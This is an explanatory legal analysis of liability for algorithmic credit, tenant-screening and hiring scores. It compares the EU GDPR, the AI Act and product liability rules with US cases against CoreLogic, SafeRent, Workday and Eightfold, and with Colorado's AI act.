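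People can also contest a decision, give their side and have a human decide. The committee explains that this right applies only to decisions the company itself makes. A borrower can therefore ask SCHUFA to review a decisive score, but only the bank can reverse the refusal. Changes to section 30 that took effect at the same time cover consumer lenders that use automated processing to assess applicants. On request, the lender must explain the logic and risks of the processing and its role in the decision, and have a person review the result. The text doesn't expressly require the lender to disclose its cutoff.

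### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classes AI systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Some systems on the Act's high-risk list are exempt if they don't materially influence decisions, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A supplier of credit scores can therefore tell from its system's purpose whether the system is high-risk, without finding out how strongly each bank relies on the score.

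The Act calls the supplier a *provider* and the organisation using the system a *deployer*.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Records how the system works and meets the rules, and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs under its control |
| Accuracy | Achieves an appropriate level and states how it measured it | Monitors the system and checks that any data it enters are suitable |
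| Instructions for use | Explains the system's purpose, limits and output | Follows the instructions |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent people to do so |

Banks must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a credit-scoring system. But the Act doesn't specify which measure of accuracy the provider should report. A provider might report only the AUROC, and a bank couldn't work out from that what risk it accepts at its cutoff.

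A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that uses a marketing score to refuse loans would probably become a provider. Choosing a cutoff within the range the instructions allow probably wouldn't make a bank a provider. A bank that builds its own AI model and uses a SCHUFA score as one input may be the provider of that model from the start.

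The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so the score that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026 could be exempt. It is also debatable whether that score, a table of 12 criteria, counts as an AI system, even if SCHUFA used statistical methods to set the points.

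Germany has named its financial regulator, BaFin, to oversee AI systems that BaFin-supervised firms provide or use in regulated financial activities, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt. SCHUFA is a credit agency rather than a bank, so a different authority may oversee it as a provider. In that case, no single authority would automatically examine both the score and the cutoff.

### What product liability covers

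The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must normally show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

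Suppose a fault in sepsis software gives a patient too low a score, and the hospital has also set its alert level too high. If both contributed to the patient's injury, the supplier can't reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the hospital, although it may be able to recover part of the compensation from the hospital. If the score was sound and only the hospital's alert level was wrong, the software may not be defective. The supplier could still be liable if its own default setting or instructions made the product unsafe. It can also be liable for defects that a later update introduces.

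The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. Someone who loses a €5,000 loan because of a faulty score therefore can't normally claim under it, and would have to seek compensation under another law, such as the GDPR.

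## Tenant screening and hiring software in American courts

Someone who is refused an apartment because of a biased score can sue under the Fair Housing Act, and two cases have tested whether the Act applies to the company that supplied the score as well as to the landlord. Both were against the same tenant-screening company, which won the first as CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions and settled the second as SafeRent Solutions.

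The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, national origin or certain other characteristics. A tenant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. In a *disparate impact* claim, the tenant must first show that a practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected group. The defendant can then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest, and the tenant can reply that a less harmful practice would serve it too.

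### A filter set by the landlord

Carmen Arroyo lived in a Connecticut building managed by WinnResidential. In April 2016 she applied to move to a larger apartment with her son Mikhail, whom an accident had left severely disabled. WinnResidential checked his record with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software, which returned "Record(s) Found", and the on-site manager refused the application. Months later Arroyo learned that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She got the charge withdrawn, and Mikhail moved in about 14 months after the refusal.

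CrimSAFE is a configurable filter rather than a risk score. According to the Second Circuit in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the landlord chooses which types of offence count, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. For example, a two-year-old shoplifting charge would produce a match for a landlord that looks back three years for such charges, but not for one that looks back only one year.

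The software doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to be a bad tenant, so there is no calibration to test. A supplier can check that each record belongs to the right person. Testing whether people with such records make worse tenants would evaluate the landlord's rule rather than the software.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023, points out that landlords had to choose from 36 categories of offence that CoreLogic had drawn up. One category combined certain traffic accidents with vandalism, so a landlord couldn't screen out vandals without also screening out some drivers.

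### Five things the landlord controlled

After a ten-day trial in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, Judge Vanessa Bryant (2023) found for CoreLogic on the Fair Housing Act claims. She treated whether the Act applied to the company as a preliminary question. On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, rejected that approach. It held that the Act excludes no class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable even though it doesn't rent out homes.

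The court nevertheless upheld the result, because Arroyo hadn't proved that CoreLogic was the *proximate cause* of the refusal. This test requires a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. It isn't enough that the harm was foreseeable. The harm must come at the first step after the conduct, and here several decisions by the landlord came in between. The court said that the landlord controlled:

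1. how CrimSAFE was configured, including which records counted and how far back to look;
2. which employees could see the full criminal record report;
3. what message accompanied the report and appeared in any refusal letter;
4. whether a report led to action or further investigation, and whether a refusal letter went out;
5. whether to approve or deny the application.

WinnResidential described its role differently when Arroyo complained to a state agency. The company said it didn't know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The Second Circuit recounts this statement but doesn't return to it when discussing causation.

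The statement suggests that the landlord did little of what the list says it could do. By default, every new CrimSAFE user could see the full records, but WinnResidential had hidden them from on-site staff, fearing that leasing commissions might influence their decisions. The report included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant, but the leasing agent only told Arroyo that the application had failed. The court considered these the landlord's own choices, and they are also what one would expect from a landlord that treats the software's result as final.

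Arroyo argued that WinnResidential had acted as a "cat's paw". Under this theory, an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. The court said that CoreLogic had supplied accurate information according to the landlord's own criteria, and that even if those criteria were discriminatory, they hadn't originated with CoreLogic.

CoreLogic also did not have to stop landlords from choosing harsh settings. Federal law allows screening companies to report charges less than seven years old, and the court thought liability for making them available would reach far beyond the first step.

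Other suppliers could still lose under this ruling. Proximate cause is a question of fact, and an appeals court overturns a trial judge's finding on it only if the finding is clearly wrong. A trial judge who heard evidence of a less flexible product, or of landlords with less real choice, could reach a different conclusion.

### A score with the landlord's cutoff

The second case concerned the SafeRent Score, a product much closer to a credit score. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent, applied for a flat in Massachusetts. The management company refused her because her score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but the company replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

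Louis and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022. According to their complaint, the score ran from 200 to 800 and drew on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions, but not on vouchers. Each landlord chose a minimum score and could set a range in which it would accept applicants with conditions. SafeRent compared the applicant's score with these cutoffs and told the landlord to accept, decline or accept conditionally. The landlord couldn't change the formula and chose its cutoffs without knowing the weights.

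The table compares the two products. The facts about CrimSAFE come from the trial, but those about the SafeRent Score are allegations.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|
| Information that counts | Landlord chooses from the supplier's categories | Supplier chooses |
| How it is combined | A record either matches the settings or doesn't | Supplier's undisclosed formula |
| Where the line falls | Landlord's settings | Landlord's minimum score |
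| What the landlord receives | Whether records matched, with details available | A score and a recommendation |
| Final decision | Landlord | Landlord, which told Louis it couldn't override the result |

Leaving out vouchers could matter even if the score was well calibrated overall. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same score, and 160 (16%) would fail to pay their rent. That includes 144 of the 800 without vouchers (18%) but only 16 of the 200 with vouchers (8%), because a public agency pays most of their rent. A landlord willing to accept a 10% risk would set its cutoff above this score and refuse all 1,000, including the voucher holders, whose risk is within its limit. Only a separate calibration test for voucher holders would show the error.

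The cutoff also affects the size of any racial disparity. Suppose 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants score at least 450, while 60% and 35% score at least 600. A landlord that raises its cutoff from 450 to 600 widens the gap from 6 percentage points to 25. The supplier needs to know the cutoff to calculate the gap. Although the landlord sets the cutoff, it can't change the formula, which produces a gap at both cutoffs.

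### What the 2023 ruling decided

In July 2023, six days after Bryant's decision for CoreLogic, Massachusetts federal judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2023) let the housing claims against SafeRent go ahead. SafeRent argued that it didn't make housing decisions. Kelley answered that the Act concerns the consequences of an action and isn't limited to those who make the final decision. On the facts alleged, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision because it alone controlled how the scores were calculated. It had also marketed the score as a way to "automate human judgment".

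At this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and ask whether they state a plausible claim. The plaintiffs cited national figures, including median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. They had not yet proved how SafeRent weighted credit history, or that Black and Hispanic applicants were refused more often at the landlord's properties. Kelley found it reasonable to infer that a score based largely on credit history would produce a similar disparity, and declined to penalise the plaintiffs for not knowing a formula that SafeRent kept secret.

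Kelley distinguished the CoreLogic decision because it had followed a trial and concerned a different product. The two rulings are therefore compatible, even though the same company won one case and lost the other within a week on much the same argument. Kelley's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Second Circuit's doesn't bind courts in Massachusetts.

SafeRent's chances under the Second Circuit's test are uncertain. The plaintiffs could have argued that the scoring policy, unlike CrimSAFE's settings, originated with the supplier. But the landlord set the cutoff and refused the application, and a court applying the first-step rule strictly might have rejected the claim on that ground. The experience of the second plaintiff, Douglas, would have helped SafeRent. Her landlord also refused her at first but accepted her on appeal, which shows that at least one landlord could overrule the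 recommendation.

### What the settlement changed

SafeRent settled before trial, and the court gave final approval on 20 November 2024. The company agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Up to $1.175 million of this was for applicants, and the court awarded $1.1 million in lawyers' fees and costs.

The restrictions last five years. Reports for landlords that buy SafeRent's "Affordable" model may not include a SafeRent Score, or a recommendation based on a screening score, unless the score has passed validation for voucher holders, according to *Motion to Certify the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024), filed by Cohen Milstein, one of the firms representing the plaintiffs. Other customers that want a SafeRent Score must certify that the applicant doesn't currently have a voucher, as Bloomberg Law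 reported in *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops a new screening score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it, according to Fortune (2024).

For voucher holders, landlords get the background records but no score to compare with a cutoff. The restrictions don't stop a landlord from setting a cutoff for other applicants, or from reading the same credit history and refusing a voucher holder because of it.

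The SafeRent settlement doesn't establish that the company's score was discriminatory, badly calibrated or unsuitable for voucher holders. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024) states that nobody may use the agreement as evidence that SafeRent admitted wrongdoing. The company maintained that its scores were lawful and said litigation was "time-consuming and expensive", according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The settlement amount reflects both sides' guesses about the cost and likely outcome of a trial, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the score did.

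The court's order confirms how the pipeline worked. It required SafeRent to identify the applicants for whom it had recommended "decline" or "accept with conditions" based on the score and "the threshold that the housing provider had set".

### The government's argument and the industry's reply

The US government supported the tenants in both cases. In its 2023 brief to the Second Circuit, the Justice Department argued that the words "otherwise make unavailable" must cover more than landlords' own refusals, because the Act prohibits those separately. It compared screening companies with home insurers. Courts have held that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing cover, because lenders won't give a mortgage on an uninsured home. The insurer can be liable even though the lender could drop that requirement. The department argued that a favourable screening report has likewise often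 become a condition of renting.

The department accepted that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant but said it shouldn't settle the matter. It wanted the trial court to examine how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's recommendations, how other landlords used the software, and how CoreLogic marketed it. CoreLogic had told landlords that CrimSAFE "relieves your staff from the burden of interpreting criminal search results".

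The Second Circuit agreed with the first half of this argument. It cited the insurance cases to show that the Act can reach companies other than landlords, but it didn't explain why an insurer's refusal is direct enough when it, too, keeps the buyer from getting the home only because of someone else's decision, the lender's requirement of insurance. One possible difference is that an insurer withholds something the buyer needs, while a screening company supplies a report that the landlord is free to ignore.

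The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents credit bureaus and screening companies, argued for the industry in both courts. In its *Memorandum in Support of Defendant SafeRent Solutions, LLC's Motion to Dismiss* (2023), CDIA argued that a company with no authority over a decision can't be liable for it. It said that if a landlord adopts a cutoff and never departs from it, that is the landlord's choice and "its sole risk to bear". In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2024), in the CoreLogic appeal, CDIA added that screening companies simply provide data and sometimes tools for using it.

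CDIA also pointed to the refusal notices that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, which state that the reporting agency didn't make the decision. But landlords have to include this statement whatever their practice, so it isn't evidence of how much a particular landlord relied on the report.

CDIA's strongest practical point is that fixed cutoffs can prevent discrimination, because a landlord that makes exceptions may make them more readily for white applicants. But the more consistently a landlord follows its cutoff, the more often the score determines the outcome. CDIA treats that consistency as proof that the landlord has its own policy, whereas under the European court's "draws strongly" test it would count towards treating the supplier's score as a decision.

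CDIA cites a study by the credit bureau Experian in which applicants with credit scores from 501 to 699 were seven times as likely to default on a lease as those with 700 or more. That finding supports using credit information to rank tenants in general, but it doesn't address the complaint that the same score may mean a lower risk for voucher holders, because a public agency pays most of their rent.

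### Hiring software as the employer's agent

In hiring, plaintiffs have tried a different way to hold the software supplier liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a California federal court in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

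Federal laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the theory that Workday was an agent, but rejected his claim that it was an employment agency. A company can become an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates at the first stage. Lin distinguished this from providing software that mechanically applies criteria the employer has set. CrimSAFE, as the Second Circuit described it, would seem to be software of that kind. A supplier that devises its own score and recommends whom to reject is more like an agent.

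In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. The standard at that stage is lenient, and neither order found that Workday's software was biased. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

### A match score as a consumer report

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. They allege that it collects information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each applicant matches a job. They argue that the score is therefore a *consumer report* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a term that covers information a reporting agency supplies about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics for use in decisions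 about credit, insurance or employment.

If the plaintiffs are right, employers would need an applicant's written permission before getting the score, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to let applicants see their files and dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs wouldn't have to show that the score disadvantages any group, or that an employer followed it.

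Whether a software company is a reporting agency depends largely on where its information comes from. A company that only helps an employer sort the applications it receives has a better argument that it isn't one. Eightfold says its platform uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media.

Tenant-screening companies already accept that their reports fall under this law. CDIA even used the law as a defence, because it assigns separate duties to the agency and the user of a report. The Eightfold plaintiffs are therefore asking the court to give Eightfold a status that the screening industry regards as protection from discrimination claims.

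### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado's legislature tried to assign duties in advance, so that a court wouldn't have to work out afterwards who had made a decision. Its 2024 AI act, as first passed, covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and loans. It required both the developer and the deployer to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

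The developer had to tell deployers the system's purpose and known limits, the kinds of data it was trained on and how the developer had evaluated it. The deployer had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and tell people when it was using the system. After an unfavourable decision, it had to give reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person. A landlord's cutoff would most naturally have come under the deployer's impact assessment, which would have been of little use without the developer's test results.

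Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, so anyone who needs to know the duties now in force should check the current statute and the attorney general's rules, not the 2024 text.

### Causation, agency or the kind of document

The three theories can lead to different results for the same pipeline. Suppose a supplier scores 1,000 applicants, its customer sets a cutoff score of 60, and the customer's staff reject all 400 applicants below it without opening their files.

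Under the Second Circuit's causation test, the supplier would stress that the customer chose the cutoff and could have opened the files. The unopened files help the applicants under the agency theory, because they suggest that the customer handed the first stage of hiring to the supplier. The consumer-report theory depends on whether the supplier assembled information about people and sold it for use in decisions of this kind, regardless of whether anyone opened the files.

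Now suppose the staff read every file and accept 150 of the 400 after all. That makes it harder to argue that the supplier caused the remaining rejections or acted as the customer's agent, but the score is still the same kind of document.

The theories also differ in what they offer applicants. Causation and agency can make a supplier liable for a discriminatory score, while the reporting law mainly gives people access to information about themselves and a way to correct it. This can help a great deal, as when Arroyo got the shoplifting charge withdrawn once she knew about it. Bryant had awarded $4,000 because CoreLogic refused to release Mikhail's file without a document that Arroyo couldn't legally obtain. The Second Circuit reversed that award because Arroyo never sent a valid copy of the certificate that CoreLogic later agreed to accept, but it acknowledged that seeing the file sooner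 would have let her clear the charge sooner.
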